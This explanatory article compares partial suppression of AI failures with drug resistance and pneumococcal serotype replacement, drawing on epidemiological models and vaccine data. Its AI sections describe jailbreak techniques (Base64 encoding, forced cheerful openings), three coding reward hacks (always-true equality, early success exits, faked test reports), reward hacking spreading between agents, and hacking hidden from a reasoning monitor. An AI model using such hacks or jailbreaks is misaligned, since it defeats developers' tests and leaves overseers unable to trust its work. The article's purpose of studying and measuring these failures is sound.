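# Partial suppression of AI failures and the survival or spread of resistant variants

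## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence for it?

Partial suppression of AI failures occurs when a measure such as safety training, a penalty or a patch reduces some of an AI system's failures but leaves others wholly or partly untouched. A failure variant is one identifiable way of going wrong, such as a family of trick prompts or a method of cheating on a test. Few would dispute that untouched variants can survive. The stronger claim is that they become more common because the measure has removed a competitor, much as drug-resistant bacteria can spread once a drug has cleared the susceptible bacteria around them. Epidemiologists have models and long records of that process, which help clarify what the AI claim implies.

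### Susceptible and resistant strains

Strains are genetically distinct versions of one pathogen. A drug clears susceptible strains but not resistant ones. Resistance comes in degrees, but modellers often simplify it to all or nothing. Colijn, Cohen and colleagues (2009) did so in *What is the mechanism for persistent coexistence of drug-susceptible and drug-resistant strains*, which models *Streptococcus pneumoniae* (pneumococcus), a bacterium that many people carry in the nose and throat without symptoms but that can cause pneumonia and meningitis. In their model, treatment has no effect on the resistant strain, so a treated person who carried only the susceptible strain becomes uninfected, while one who carried both still carries the resistant strain.

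Treatment of this kind is imperfect because it reaches only part of the pathogen population, and it can also enlarge the part it misses. *Mathematical analysis of a two-strain tuberculosis model in Bangladesh* includes a step called amplification, in which first-line therapy fails in a patient with susceptible tuberculosis and the patient develops a resistant infection.

Outcomes differ considerably between bacteria. Colijn and colleagues note that *Staphylococcus aureus* became almost universally resistant to penicillin within a few years of the drug's introduction. In Spain, by contrast, the proportion of pneumococcal samples with reduced susceptibility to penicillin stayed around 60% in non-invasive infections from the late 1980s to 1996. The simplest models predict that resistant strains either take over or die out. According to *Population structure across scales facilitates coexistence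 and spatial heterogeneity of antibiotic-resistant infections*, infections in a model of a single well-mixed population switch from wholly susceptible to wholly resistant once the treated fraction passes a threshold.

The mechanism behind such a takeover is competitive release. Treatment reduces the number of susceptible infections and how often they spread to new hosts, which creates what *Dynamical Models of the Interactions Between Vaccination and Antibiotic Resistance* calls "ecological space" for the resistant strain. This only happens if the strains compete, and not all do. In *How competition governs whether moderate or aggressive treatment minimizes antibiotic resistance*, Colijn and Cohen (2015) built a model with a similarity coefficient that runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the strains compete for the same hosts, so suppressing the susceptible strain helps the resistant one spread. At 0,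 infection with one strain doesn't affect infection with the other, so the resistant strain gains nothing from the suppression. It can even lose, because some resistant bacteria arise from susceptible ones, for example by mutation, and treatment leaves fewer susceptible bacteria to produce them. Anyone who claims that resistant AI failures displace suppressed ones therefore needs to explain what the variants compete for.

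### Safety training and the failures it can miss

Large language models learn most of what they can do in pretraining, by predicting text from a very large corpus. Later safety training teaches them to refuse certain requests or avoid certain outputs. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) followed a published recipe for safety training. They fine-tuned on a mixture of examples that included safety data, then used preference optimisation, which shifts a model towards the better of two answers.

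A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model gives help it was trained to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes it as replacing a prompt P, which the model would refuse, with a modified prompt P′ in the hope of getting an on-topic answer to P. One of the paper's examples encodes the request in Base64, a scheme for writing binary data as ordinary characters. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of the time, had learned to read Base64 in pretraining, but their safety training probably contained no requests in that form, and their refusals did not carry over to it. Another jailbreak in the paper tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase that a refusal would be very unlikely to follow. The two attacks work differently, so training against one may not protect against the other. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*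 (2026) repeats the diagnosis that safety training uses limited data and tends to overfit to the patterns in it. It also tests whether attacks that a model resists individually succeed in combination.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Reward hacking occurs when the model earns the score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a coding environment with three ways to do this. The model can redefine equality so that every comparison is true, end the program with a success code before the tests check anything, or alter the test report to read "passed". A developer who blocks only early exits has suppressed one of the three variants.

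A learned shortcut is a feature that a model relies on and that predicts the right answer in training but not in use. For example, an image classifier may identify cows by the grass behind them. Training data may contain several shortcuts at once. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports an experiment with four. Accuracy on the group of examples where the model did worst stayed near zero until the correction covered all four shortcuts, except in one combination. The model's average margin in favour of the right answer on that group, a finer measure, improved with each additional shortcut covered, so accuracy alone did not show this progress.

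### Persistence, rising share and displacement

If someone says after a fix for variant A that variant B is now the main problem, they could mean any of three things. B may have persisted at about its old absolute rate. B may make up a larger share of the remaining failures. Or B's absolute rate may have risen because A is gone, which is the only one of the three that counts as displacement.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts against a model. Variant A causes 90 failures and variant B causes 10. The developer then trains the model against A, and the tester runs the prompts again.

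| | Failures from A | Failures from B | All failures | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before suppression | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| After, if B persists | 9 | 10 | 19 | 53% |
| After, if B displaces A | 9 | 40 | 49 | 82% |

If B persists, it causes as many failures as before, and its share rises from 10% to 53% only because the total falls. Under displacement, B would cause more failures than before, say 40. Even then the total would fall by about half, so displacement alone does not make the fix a bad choice.

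Pneumococcal vaccines provide real counterparts to these cases, because each vaccine covers some serotypes (varieties that differ in the sugar capsule around the bacterium) and misses others. *Reduction of Streptococcus pneumoniae in upper respiratory tract cultures* follows one population before and after such vaccines were introduced. Serotype 3, which the ten-type vaccine used there does not cover, persisted and made up a larger proportion of the pneumococcal samples afterwards, but its absolute numbers did not change significantly. Several other uncovered serotypes, including 11A and 23B, did become more common in absolute terms. *A mathematical model of serotype replacement in pneumococcal carriage following vaccination* cites a similar rise in the United States, where invasive disease from non-vaccine serotypes in children under two rose from 13 to 19 cases per 100,000 a year within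 four years of a vaccine's introduction. Total disease can fall substantially even when uncovered serotypes become more common. In the surveillance data that *Quantifying the mechanisms of vaccine-induced serotype replacement in Streptococcus pneumoniae* analyses, serotypes outside the thirteen-type vaccine expanded between 2002 and 2023, while total invasive disease in children fell from 4.8 to 2.86 per 100,000.

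Shares can mislead in AI research too. *Beacon* (2025) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to favour answers that please the user over better ones. The language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct made most of its errors on emotionally framed questions, so the researchers added an instruction to disregard the user's feelings. Emotional framing then accounted for 68.75% of the errors, up from 62.5%, and a new type called tone penalty accounted for the other 31.25%. The researchers call this a "whack-a-mole" effect. But accuracy also fell from 88.0% to 78.67%, so the error rate rose from 12% to about 21%. Multiplying shares by error rates shows that emotional-framing errors rose from roughly 7.5% of all questions to nearly 15%. The instruction did not suppress these errors, so their removal cannot explain why tone-penalty errors appeared, at nearly 7% of questions.

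### The need for an untreated control

Even if A falls and B rises in absolute terms, B might have risen without the treatment. Distinguishing this from displacement requires a comparison with a similar population that did not receive the treatment.

Before-and-after comparisons can mislead without a control group. *Effects of Community-Wide Vaccination with PCV-7 on Pneumococcal Nasopharyngeal Carriage* (Roca, Hill and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial in The Gambia in which everyone in 11 villages was offered a seven-type pneumococcal vaccine. In 10 control villages, people older than 30 months got an unrelated meningococcal vaccine instead. Four to six months later, the proportion of adults carrying non-vaccine serotypes had dropped from 41.0% to 27.8% in the vaccinated villages, but it had dropped further in the control villages, from 41.7% to 20.5%. Relative to the control, the uncovered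 serotypes were therefore more common after vaccination. The difference was gone by the surveys at 12 and 22 months. For ethical reasons, the researchers also gave the pneumococcal vaccine to young children in the control villages, which may have narrowed any gap between the two groups.

A variant can also appear to spread only because it has become easier to detect. Standard laboratory culture tends to pick up only the dominant serotype in a sample, so clearing that serotype can reveal another that was there all along. Olwagen, Adrian and colleagues (2017) call this unmasking in *Use of Multiplex Quantitative PCR To Evaluate the Impact of Pneumococcal Conjugate*. To distinguish it from true replacement, they used a genetic test that can detect several serotypes at once. At 16 months of age, 62.2% of vaccinated children carried non-vaccine serotypes, compared with 37.8% of unvaccinated children.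 The researchers attributed the difference to both mechanisms. Serotype 19A was both more prevalent and denser in vaccinated children, which they interpreted as replacement, while some other serotypes were only denser, and so easier to find. The same error can occur in AI testing, because a red-teamer (someone who attacks a model to find its weaknesses) may stop at the first jailbreak that works and then record B only after a patch has disabled A.

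AI researchers have the advantage of being able to copy a model exactly and treat only one of the copies. Chang and colleagues gave 150 small models the same safety training and measured how often each complied with each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. These rates correlated at 0.984 on average between models that came from the same pretraining run and differed only in the order of their later training examples, but at 0.811 between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. The jailbreak template that worked best on one model also worked best on its partner in 67% of same-run pairs, but in only 27% of separate-run pairs. A fair control therefore starts from the same pretrained model and goes through the same later training, without the suppression. It also needs several repetitions, because reshuffling the training examples alone changed the most effective template in a third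 of same-run pairs.

A control also has to measure the quantity in dispute. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) on a small training run in which the scoring put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while hacking-related terms in its reasoning fell by 61%. In a comparable run in which the scoring had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure suppressed the mentions, but it doesn't show whether the pressure also caused the extra hacking, which may grow during reinforcement learning without such pressure.

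### Three populations in which AI variants might compete

"Strain", "host" and "treatment" do not have a single meaning for AI. Failure variants could plausibly compete in at least three populations, and evidence from one does not automatically apply to the others.

| Population | Strain | Host | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours within one model during training | A shortcut or reward hack | A training example or an attempt at a task | A penalty, a repaired scorer or corrected data |
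| Jailbreaks circulating among users | A family of jailbreaks | A user who knows and uses it | A model update or filter that blocks it |
| Strategies copied between agents | A strategy, such as a way to cheat on tests | An AI agent | Review of the agents' work, or retraining |

Within a single model, the variants would compete for reinforcement. A program that exits early with a success code already earns full marks, so the other two coding hacks can't raise the score on that attempt. If a penalty removes the advantage of exiting early, the model may try the other hacks more often, and training may strengthen them. It may equally learn to solve the problem, so that honest solutions replace the early exits. Testing the claim therefore requires measuring how often each behaviour occurs per attempt, in training runs with and without the penalty.

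The scarce resource for jailbreaks in circulation is users' attention. Wei and colleagues describe people discovering and sharing jailbreaks in a decentralised way. A person with a jailbreak that works has little reason to look for another, but a patch that blocks it may send that person to a variant the patch missed. The analogy is loose, partly because a patch changes the model and so reaches every user at once. Testing for displacement here also requires records of use, because displacement would mean that more people use the missed variant. Running a fixed set of prompts shows only whether that variant still works.

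Agents come closest to the biological case, because a behavior can pass from one agent to another. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, often alongside other agents with which it shares code and plans. Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that a reward-hacking strategy elicited in one coding agent can spread to others. Agents built on small open-weight models induced it even in agents built on stronger proprietary models. Code review, whether by the coding agent itself or by a separate verifier, reduced the number of hacks in the delivered work. To find displacement in such a system, a researcher would need at least two hacks that are spreading and a review that catches only one of them. The researcher would then compare how many agents adopt the other hack with and without that review.

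## When does treatment let a resistant strain replace a susceptible one?

Two strains that infect the same hosts compete for uninfected hosts. The level of treatment at which the resistant strain takes over depends on how well the drug works and how much fitness that strain loses by being resistant.

### The threshold for replacement

In the single-population model from *Population structure across scales facilitates coexistence and spatial heterogeneity of antibiotic-resistant infections*, every host can infect every other host. A host carries at most one strain, recovers at a rate $g$, and can then catch either strain again. An untreated host with the susceptible strain infects others at a rate $\kappa$. A fraction $f$ of hosts receive the drug whenever they catch an infection, and the drug reduces their transmission of the susceptible strain by a fraction $e$. This efficacy measures only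 the reduction in transmission, and treated hosts stay infected as long as untreated ones. The drug has no effect on the resistant strain, but resistance itself reduces transmission by a fraction $c$, so hosts with that strain infect others at a rate $\kappa(1-c)$, treated or not.

The basic reproduction number, $R_0$, is the average number of new cases that one case causes in a population with no other cases. An infection lasts $1/g$ on average, so for the susceptible and resistant strains

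$$R_{0,\text{sus}} = \frac{\kappa}{g}\left[(1-f) + f(1-e)\right] = \frac{\kappa}{g}(1-ef), \qquad R_{0,\text{res}} = \frac{\kappa}{g}(1-c).$$

As infections spread, fewer hosts remain uninfected, so each case causes fewer new ones. The number of infections levels off when each case causes exactly one new case, which happens when the uninfected share of the population has fallen to $1/R_0$. A strain with an $R_0$ of 2 therefore needs at least half the hosts to be uninfected to persist, while a strain with an $R_0$ of 2.5 needs only 40%. If both are present, the fitter strain keeps spreading until only 40% of hosts are uninfected. Each case of the other strain then causes only 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 new cases, so that strain dies out, an outcome called competitive exclusion.

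The resistant strain wins if its $R_0$ is the larger, which means that $1-c > 1-ef$, or

$$f > \frac{c}{e}.$$

Suppose resistance reduces transmission by 10% ($c = 0.1$) and the drug halves transmission ($e = 0.5$). The threshold is then 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the resistant strain takes over once more than 20% of hosts receive treatment. The table shows this example with the paper's transmission rate of 0.25 a day and recovery rate of 0.1 a day, which give an untreated $R_0$ of 2.5.

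| Hosts treated | $R_0$, susceptible | $R_0$, resistant | Infections that are resistant | Hosts infected | Hosts infected if no resistant strain existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.50 | 2.25 | 0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 10% | 2.38 | 2.25 | 0% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| 19% | 2.26 | 2.25 | 0% | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| 21% | 2.24 | 2.25 | 100% | 55.6% | 55.3% |
| 50% | 1.88 | 2.25 | 100% | 55.6% | 46.7% |
| 100% | 1.25 | 2.25 | 100% | 55.6% | 20.0% |

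In this model, infections change from all susceptible to all resistant as treatment coverage rises from 19% to 21%. At exactly 20%, the two strains are equally fit and any mixture of them can persist. Raising coverage above 20% does not reduce infections further. Treating everyone would reduce infections to 20% of hosts if the resistant strain did not exist, but with it they stay at 55.6%. This is still lower than the 60% without treatment, so replacement removes most of the drug's potential benefit but does not leave more hosts infected than if no one were treated.

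These figures describe where the population ends up, and getting there can take a long time. At 21% coverage, the resistant strain's advantage is so small that, while rare, the strain would need about three and a half years to double. At 50% coverage, it would double in about five weeks. A short study at coverage just above the threshold could easily miss a replacement that was under way.

A more effective drug lowers the threshold. If resistance still reduces a strain's spread by 10%, a drug that cuts transmission by 90% lets the resistant strain replace the susceptible one at 11% coverage instead of 20%. If resistance reduces spread by more than the drug does for the susceptible strain ($c > e$), the resistant strain loses even when everyone is treated. The same formula applies to a drug that speeds recovery instead of reducing transmission. If treatment raises the recovery rate from $g$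 to $g+\tau$, then $e = \tau/(g+\tau)$ and the threshold is $f = c(g+\tau)/\tau$.

To predict displacement among AI failures this way, a researcher would have to estimate the measure's coverage, its effect on the variant it covers, and any disadvantage the uncovered variant has because it is different. The variants would also have to compete as completely as these strains do, where a host infected with one strain cannot catch the other.

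### When treatment also creates resistant infections

In the model above, treatment helps the resistant strain only by holding back its competitor. Treatment can also turn susceptible infections into resistant ones, the step that tuberculosis modellers call amplification. Kuddus, Meehan and colleagues (2019), in *Mathematical analysis of a two-strain disease model with amplification*, added this step to a model in which people who recover become immune to both strains:

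$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{dS}{dt} &= \Lambda - (\mu + \beta_s I_s + \beta_m I_m)\,S\\
\frac{dI_s}{dt} &= (\beta_s S - \omega_s - \varphi_s - \mu)\,I_s\\
\frac{dI_m}{dt} &= (\beta_m S - \omega_m - \varphi_m - \mu)\,I_m + \rho\,\omega_s I_s\\
\frac{dR}{dt} &= \omega_m I_m + (1-\rho)\,\omega_s I_s - \mu R
\end{aligned}$$

Here $S$ is the number of people who can catch the disease, $I_s$ and $I_m$ are the numbers infected with the susceptible and resistant strains, and $R$ is the number who have recovered. New people join $S$ at a rate $\Lambda$, and the natural death rate is $\mu$ for everyone. For each strain, $\beta$ is the transmission rate, $\omega$ the rate of recovery with treatment, and $\varphi$ the rate of death from the disease. The parameter $\rho$ represents amplification. It is the proportion of people leaving treatment for the susceptible strain who have a resistant infection instead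 of being cured.

Without infection the population settles at $\Lambda/\mu$, so the two reproduction numbers are

$$R_{0s} = \frac{\Lambda\,\beta_s}{\mu(\omega_s+\varphi_s+\mu)}, \qquad R_{0m} = \frac{\Lambda\,\beta_m}{\mu(\omega_m+\varphi_m+\mu)}.$$

Neither contains $\rho$. A patient whose infection becomes resistant stops spreading the susceptible strain at the same moment as a cured patient would, so amplification doesn't change how many people one case infects with its own strain. It does change the possible outcomes, of which there are three:

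- If both reproduction numbers are below 1, the disease disappears.
- If $R_{0m}$ is above both 1 and $R_{0s}$, only the resistant strain remains.
- If $R_{0s}$ is above both 1 and $R_{0m}$, both strains remain.

The susceptible strain can never be the only one in the population, because treating it keeps producing resistant cases. The resistant strain still replaces it completely only if $R_{0m} > R_{0s}$, as in the simpler model.

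Kuddus and colleagues rewrite that condition in terms of cost and resistance. They let the resistant strain transmit at $\beta_m = (1-c)\beta_s$ and recover at $\omega_m = (1-\epsilon)\omega_s$, where $\epsilon$ is its level of resistance. At $\epsilon = 0$ patients recover as fast as they would from the susceptible strain, and at $\epsilon = 1$ they don't recover at all. If disease deaths are equally frequent for both strains and natural deaths are rare enough to ignore, the resistant strain wins when

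$$\frac{1-c}{(1-\epsilon)\omega_s + \varphi_s} > \frac{1}{\omega_s+\varphi_s}, \qquad\text{which rearranges to}\qquad \epsilon > \frac{c(\omega_s+\varphi_s)}{\omega_s}.$$

The paper gives a recovery rate of 0.2906 a year for the susceptible strain and a disease death rate of 0.37 over 3 years, or about 0.123 a year. With a fitness cost of 20%, the resistance needed for replacement is 0.2 × (0.2906 + 0.123)/0.2906, or about 0.28. The death rate is somewhat uncertain because the paper's sensitivity figures match 0.37 a year, which would raise the threshold to about 0.45. The paper's main example exceeds both thresholds, since patients with the resistant strain recover at half the normal rate ($\epsilon = 0.5$).

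A higher death rate makes replacement harder in this formula. Deaths cut both kinds of infection short, so the resistant strain gains less from surviving treatment. Kuddus and colleagues say in their commentary that a high death rate from infection helps the resistant strain, but their formula doesn't support this.

Amplification also lets the resistant strain become the more common one while it is still the less fit. Solving the equations for the state in which both strains remain gives

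$$\frac{I_m}{I_s} = \frac{\rho\,\omega_s}{\omega_m+\varphi_m+\mu}\cdot\frac{1}{1-R_{0m}/R_{0s}}.$$

Kuddus and colleagues set $\rho$ at 0.035, so 3.5% of these patients end up with a resistant infection. With the lower death rate, resistant infections make up about a quarter of the total when $R_{0m}$ is 10% below $R_{0s}$, and more than half when it is 3% below. Resistant infections can therefore be the majority even when the resistant strain has not outcompeted the susceptible one.

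Susceptible infections in this model limit the resistant strain by occupying hosts, but they also supply it with new cases. In Kuddus and colleagues' simulations with strong amplification, resistant infections became more common as the treatment rate for the susceptible strain rose to about 0.25 to 0.30 a year, and then became less common. At the peak, there were more resistant infections than if the resistant strain had circulated alone. Total infections fell as treatment increased, even while resistant infections were rising.

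Porco, Gao and colleagues (2012), in *When Does Overuse of Antibiotics Become a Tragedy of the Commons?*, found the same three outcomes in a model where people can catch the infection again after recovering. In that model, more treatment reduces total infection until the susceptible strain is gone, then has no further effect. Their second model separates mild from severe disease, and its worked example fits the cost rule. Patients spread the infection only while it is mild, and treatment shortens that stage by one eleventh, or about 9%. The resistant strain takes over if resistance reduces its transmission by less than that 9%. Treating mild infections can also increase the total amount of severe disease in this model, because some infections become resistant early and the drug then fails when the disease becomes severe.

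### Replacement after pneumococcal vaccination

Pneumococcal conjugate vaccines are an example of partial coverage. They protect against carrying certain serotypes as well as against becoming ill from them, so mass vaccination removes those serotypes from many noses and throats and leaves room for others. The formula $f > c/e$ doesn't apply exactly, because a vaccine acts before infection and a drug acts after it, but the other serotypes are released from competition in a similar way.

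There was little reason to expect a large fitness cost to prevent replacement. Cauchemez, Temime and colleagues (2006), in *S. pneumoniae transmission according to inclusion in conjugate vaccines*, followed 4,488 French schoolchildren in 2000. They estimated that children carried vaccine serotypes for 23 days on average and non-vaccine serotypes for 22. If the uncovered serotypes also spread about equally well, even modest coverage should favour them. (On the simplest model, strains so closely matched should not all have lasted until then, which is a puzzle that the next section takes up.)

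Carriage surveys before and after vaccination show how much replacement followed. *Effect of Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccination on Serotype-Specific Carriage and Invasive Disease* (Flasche, Van Hoek and colleagues, 2011) compares families in England in 2001/02 with families in 2008/09, two to three years after the seven-type vaccine was introduced. *Carriage of Streptococcus pneumoniae 3 Years after Start of Vaccination Program* covers the same vaccine in the Netherlands. *Persistence of Nasopharyngeal Pneumococcal Vaccine Serotypes and Increase of Nonvaccine Serotypes* compares infants in The Gambia before the thirteen-type vaccine was introduced and five years after.

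| Children | Carrying a covered serotype | Carrying an uncovered serotype | Carrying any pneumococcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, under 5 | 31.9% → 3.6% | 15.3% → 45.3% | 48.4% → 51.0% |
| The Gambia, infants | 33.3% → 11.4% | 53.1% → 74.4% | 85.8% → 85.5% |
| Netherlands, 24 months | 36% → 4% | 30% → 45% | 66% → 49% |

The uncovered serotypes became more common in absolute terms in all three countries. Replacement was essentially complete in England and The Gambia, where total carriage hardly changed. In the Netherlands, the rise in uncovered serotypes offset only about half the fall in covered ones, at least in the first three years.

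England's later surveys show that the change lasted. *Pneumococcal carriage in children and their household contacts* (Southern, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) reports a repeat of the survey in 2015/16, after a thirteen-type vaccine had replaced the seven-type one. None of the surveyed children under five carried any of the original seven serotypes. The share carrying serotypes outside both vaccines had risen from 8.5% in 2001/02 to 51.1%, while total carriage was 51.9%.

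None of these surveys had an unvaccinated control group, so some uncovered serotypes might have spread anyway. Southern and colleagues suggest that natural changes may have played a part. But the timing of the changes is good evidence that vaccination caused much of the replacement. The French data in *Quantifying the mechanisms of vaccine-induced serotype replacement in Streptococcus pneumoniae* include six serotypes covered by the thirteen-type vaccine but not the seven-type vaccine. As a group, they became more common while only the seven-type vaccine was in use, and began to decline in 2010, the year the thirteen-type vaccine arrived. Unrelated changes would be unlikely to reverse just then.

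Not every serotype followed this pattern. Under the seven-type vaccine, the share of Dutch two-year-olds carrying the uncovered serotype 19A rose from 2.8% in 2005 to 14.2% in 2010/11, according to *Increased carriage of non-vaccine serotypes with low invasive disease potential*. By 2012/13 it had fallen to 8.2%, even though the children surveyed had received the same vaccine. In Nepal, where a ten-type vaccine was introduced in 2015, *Impact of PCV10 Introduction on Nasopharyngeal Carriage of Streptococcus pneumoniae* reports that serotypes 3 and 19A increased in both areas studied, but that the other rising serotypes differed, including 15C and 34 in the city and 10A and 23A in the countryside. Knowing which serotypes a vaccine removes is therefore not enough to predict which ones will replace them.

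*Nasopharyngeal Carriage of Pneumococci Four Years after Community-Wide Vaccination with PCV-7* provides a counterexample from the Gambian village trial described in the previous section. In the villages where only young children had received the pneumococcal vaccine, older children and adults carried fewer non-vaccine serotypes after four years than before the trial. Carriage may have been falling in the region for other reasons, and the trial had no wholly unvaccinated villages for comparison.

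### What replaced the covered serotypes

Because serotype depends only on the capsule, a single genetic lineage can include several serotypes. Uncovered serotypes may therefore spread either when lineages that already consist mostly of them expand, or when the uncovered members of a mixed lineage replace its covered members.

The French study used 2,401 bacterial genomes to compare these explanations. In one scenario, only the sizes of the lineages changed, and in the other, only the mix of serotypes within each lineage changed. The combination that best fitted the carriage data gave 82% of the weight to the second scenario. That scenario also predicted fairly well which serotypes would cause disease in 2022–2023. Its predicted rates had a correlation of 0.82 with the observed rates, compared with 0.09 for the first scenario. For instance, one lineage consisted mainly of serotypes 19A and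 19F before vaccination. It shrank when the thirteen-type vaccine covered 19A, and later recovered with serotype 24F, which the vaccine didn't cover.

Lo, Gladstone and colleagues (2019), in *Pneumococcal lineages associated with serotype replacement and antibiotic resistance*, reached a similar conclusion from disease samples in six countries. They note that such shifts usually come from bacteria that were already present in the lineage and that the vaccine didn't cover, and less often from bacteria that switch capsules after vaccination. What looks like one strain replacing another can thus be a change within a surviving lineage. Classifying AI failures raises the same problem, since a jailbreak may look like a new variant if we sort by wording but an old one if we sort by how it works.

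### Replacement and the total amount of disease

Full replacement in carriage does not imply full replacement in disease, because some serotypes cause illness much more often than others. Flasche and colleagues found that invasive disease (infection of normally sterile parts of the body, such as the blood) fell in English children under five even though total carriage did not. Many of the replacement serotypes were relatively harmless. Five serotypes found in the 2008/09 carriage survey, including 11C and 33A, together accounted for only two of more than 13,000 disease samples that laboratories typed between 2006 and 2009.

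Feikin, Kagucia and colleagues (2013), in *Serotype-Specific Changes in Invasive Pneumococcal Disease after Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine Introduction*, pooled disease records from 19 sites for children under five. For each site, they used the trend or average before the vaccine's introduction to estimate the disease rate expected without it, then compared the actual rate with that estimate. This is weaker than an untreated control but better than a simple before-and-after comparison. By the seventh year, disease from serotypes the vaccine didn't cover was 2.81 times the expected rate. Disease from covered serotypes had fallen to 3% of the expected rate, and total disease to 49%. Despite the large displacement, the vaccine prevented about half of all cases because the covered serotypes had originally caused most of the disease. Only five sites had seven years of data, but analyzing those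 five alone gave similar results throughout.

Replacement disease varied considerably between countries and age groups. Feikin and colleagues found no significant increase in disease from uncovered serotypes among adults aged 18 to 49, but a clear increase among those aged 50 to 64. Lo and colleagues note that studies had found replacement after the thirteen-type vaccine in several countries, but not in the United States. In their own samples from children under three, uncovered serotypes caused most of the invasive disease after that vaccine in five of the six countries. The exception was Hong Kong, where two covered serotypes, 3 and 19A, caused 13 of 20 cases. These majorities don't prove displacement, because the fall in disease from covered serotypes would by itself have raised the uncovered share.

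Choi, Jit and colleagues (2011), in *7-Valent Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccination in England and Wales*, report that serotypes the vaccine did not cover replaced covered ones in disease more rapidly in Britain than in the United States. Earlier forecasts for the British programme had assumed that it would follow the American experience. *Recent advances in the epidemiology and prevention of Streptococcus pneumoniae infections*, a later review, describes the contrast as striking and hard to explain, because circumstances in the two countries are otherwise so similar.

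The benefit can also shrink over time. In England and Wales, total invasive disease declined for four years after the switch to the thirteen-type vaccine, despite some replacement. In 2014/15, disease from uncovered serotypes rose sharply, particularly in people aged 15 and over. Southern and colleagues report that among people aged 65 and over, this increase eventually cancelled out the newer vaccine's gains and returned total disease to its 2008–2010 level. Carriage surveys were of limited use in predicting this rise. The 2015/16 survey found no carriers of serotypes 8 or 12F, although both caused disease that year.

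## Why do susceptible and resistant strains often persist together?

Resistance more often levels off, as it did in Spanish pneumococci, than spreads to nearly all infections, as penicillin resistance did in *S. aureus*. If the fitter strain always drove out the other, a population with steady antibiotic use would end up with either no resistant infections or only resistant ones.

### Evidence that resistance levels off

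Emons, Blanquart and Lehtinen (2025), in *The evolution of antibiotic resistance in Europe, 1998–2019*, analysed 887 records, each tracking resistance to one antibiotic in one bacterial species in one country. They fitted three curves to each record: a flat line, a curve heading for 0% or 100%, and a curve that rises to a plateau below 100%. About a tenth of the records fitted none of these well. Among the rest, the flat line fitted best in 37% and the plateau in 21%, while 20% were still increasing and 21% were decreasing. Records that rise and then plateau are better evidence of coexistence than flat ones, because a record that looks flat could be rising too slowly to notice.

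Susceptible and resistant strains may appear to persist together only because one is slowly replacing the other. When Emons and colleagues fitted every record with a curve that ends at 0% or 100%, the median rising record would take 165 years to go from 1% to 99% resistant. But Colijn and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that slow replacement explains the pneumococcal plateaus. First, penicillin use probably shortens the carriage of susceptible strains by 3% to 12%, which gives resistant strains an advantage of about that size before any fitness cost. Even a net advantage of 1% would double the ratio of resistant to susceptible infections in five or six years. Second, resistance can change quickly when antibiotic use does. In Israel, it rises and falls two- to threefold between winter and summer.

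Falling antibiotic use doesn't explain the plateaus well either, since they occur in countries with low, medium and high use. Countries that use more of an antibiotic tend to have higher plateaus, though the correlation Emons and colleagues found is modest (0.33 on average). Treatment therefore seems to influence how much of the mixture is resistant, whereas in the threshold model it determines which one strain persists.

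### The rule against coexistence "for free"

Modellers can easily make two strains coexist in a model, even by accident. Suppose that hosts carrying strain A or B can catch the other strain, but not a second copy of the one they already have. If 90 hosts carry A and 10 carry B, then B has 90 extra hosts it can infect and A has only 10. B will gain on A until they are equally common, even if the two strains are biologically identical.

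Lipsitch, Colijn and colleagues, in *No coexistence for free*, proposed that modellers test whether a model has coexistence built in by entering two identical strains. The total amount of infection should not depend on the ratio of the two strains, and that ratio should stay where it starts, for example at 90:10. If it drifts to 50:50, the model would produce coexistence whatever the strains were like, so coexistence in that model explains nothing about resistance.

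The simplest model Colijn and colleagues used passes this test, and working through it shows what would make it fail. Hosts can carry only the susceptible strain (a share $I_S$ of the population), only the resistant strain ($I_R$), both ($D$) or neither ($X$). A host with both strains is as infectious as any other carrier but passes on only one strain at a time, so it counts as half a source of each. A host with one strain catches the other at $k$ times the normal rate, where $k$ is between 0.5 and 1. When a host with both strains is exposed again, the incoming strain may replace one of the two already present. Let $k_o$ be the relative rate of these later infections.

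Now make the strains identical, with the same transmission rate $\beta$, the same clearance rate $u$ and no treatment. If $P_S = I_S + D/2$ is the total weight of the strain labelled susceptible, adding up its gains and losses gives

$$\frac{dP_S}{dt} = (\beta X - u)\,P_S + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\beta\,(k-k_o)\,D\,(I_R - I_S).$$

The equation for the other strain is the same with the labels swapped. If $k_o = k$, the last term is zero, so both strains grow or shrink at the same proportional rate and their ratio stays constant. If $k_o$ is smaller than $k$, the last term is positive for the rarer strain and negative for the more common one, which pushes the mixture towards equality. A modeller who left out replacement ($k_o = 0$) would therefore get coexistence without adding any mechanism to explain it.

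### Coexistence in the Colijn models

Colijn and colleagues built five models that pass the test and then made the strains different. The simple model has only the features above plus treatment. Another adds a class of people currently on antibiotics, whom only the resistant strain can infect. The day-care model splits the population into two groups, one of which has more contacts and receives more treatment. In the takeover model, the susceptible strain can invade and take over hosts who carry the resistant strain, but not the reverse. The dual-transmission model lets a host with both strains pass on both at once.

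For each model, the researchers drew 10,000 sets of parameter values at random. For example, the resistant strain's transmission rate ranged from 75% to 100% of the susceptible strain's, and people received treatment once every three to twelve months. After 1,000 simulated months, a run counted as coexistence if the susceptible strain made up between 1% and 99% of infections. Even under this broad definition, most runs ended with a single strain.

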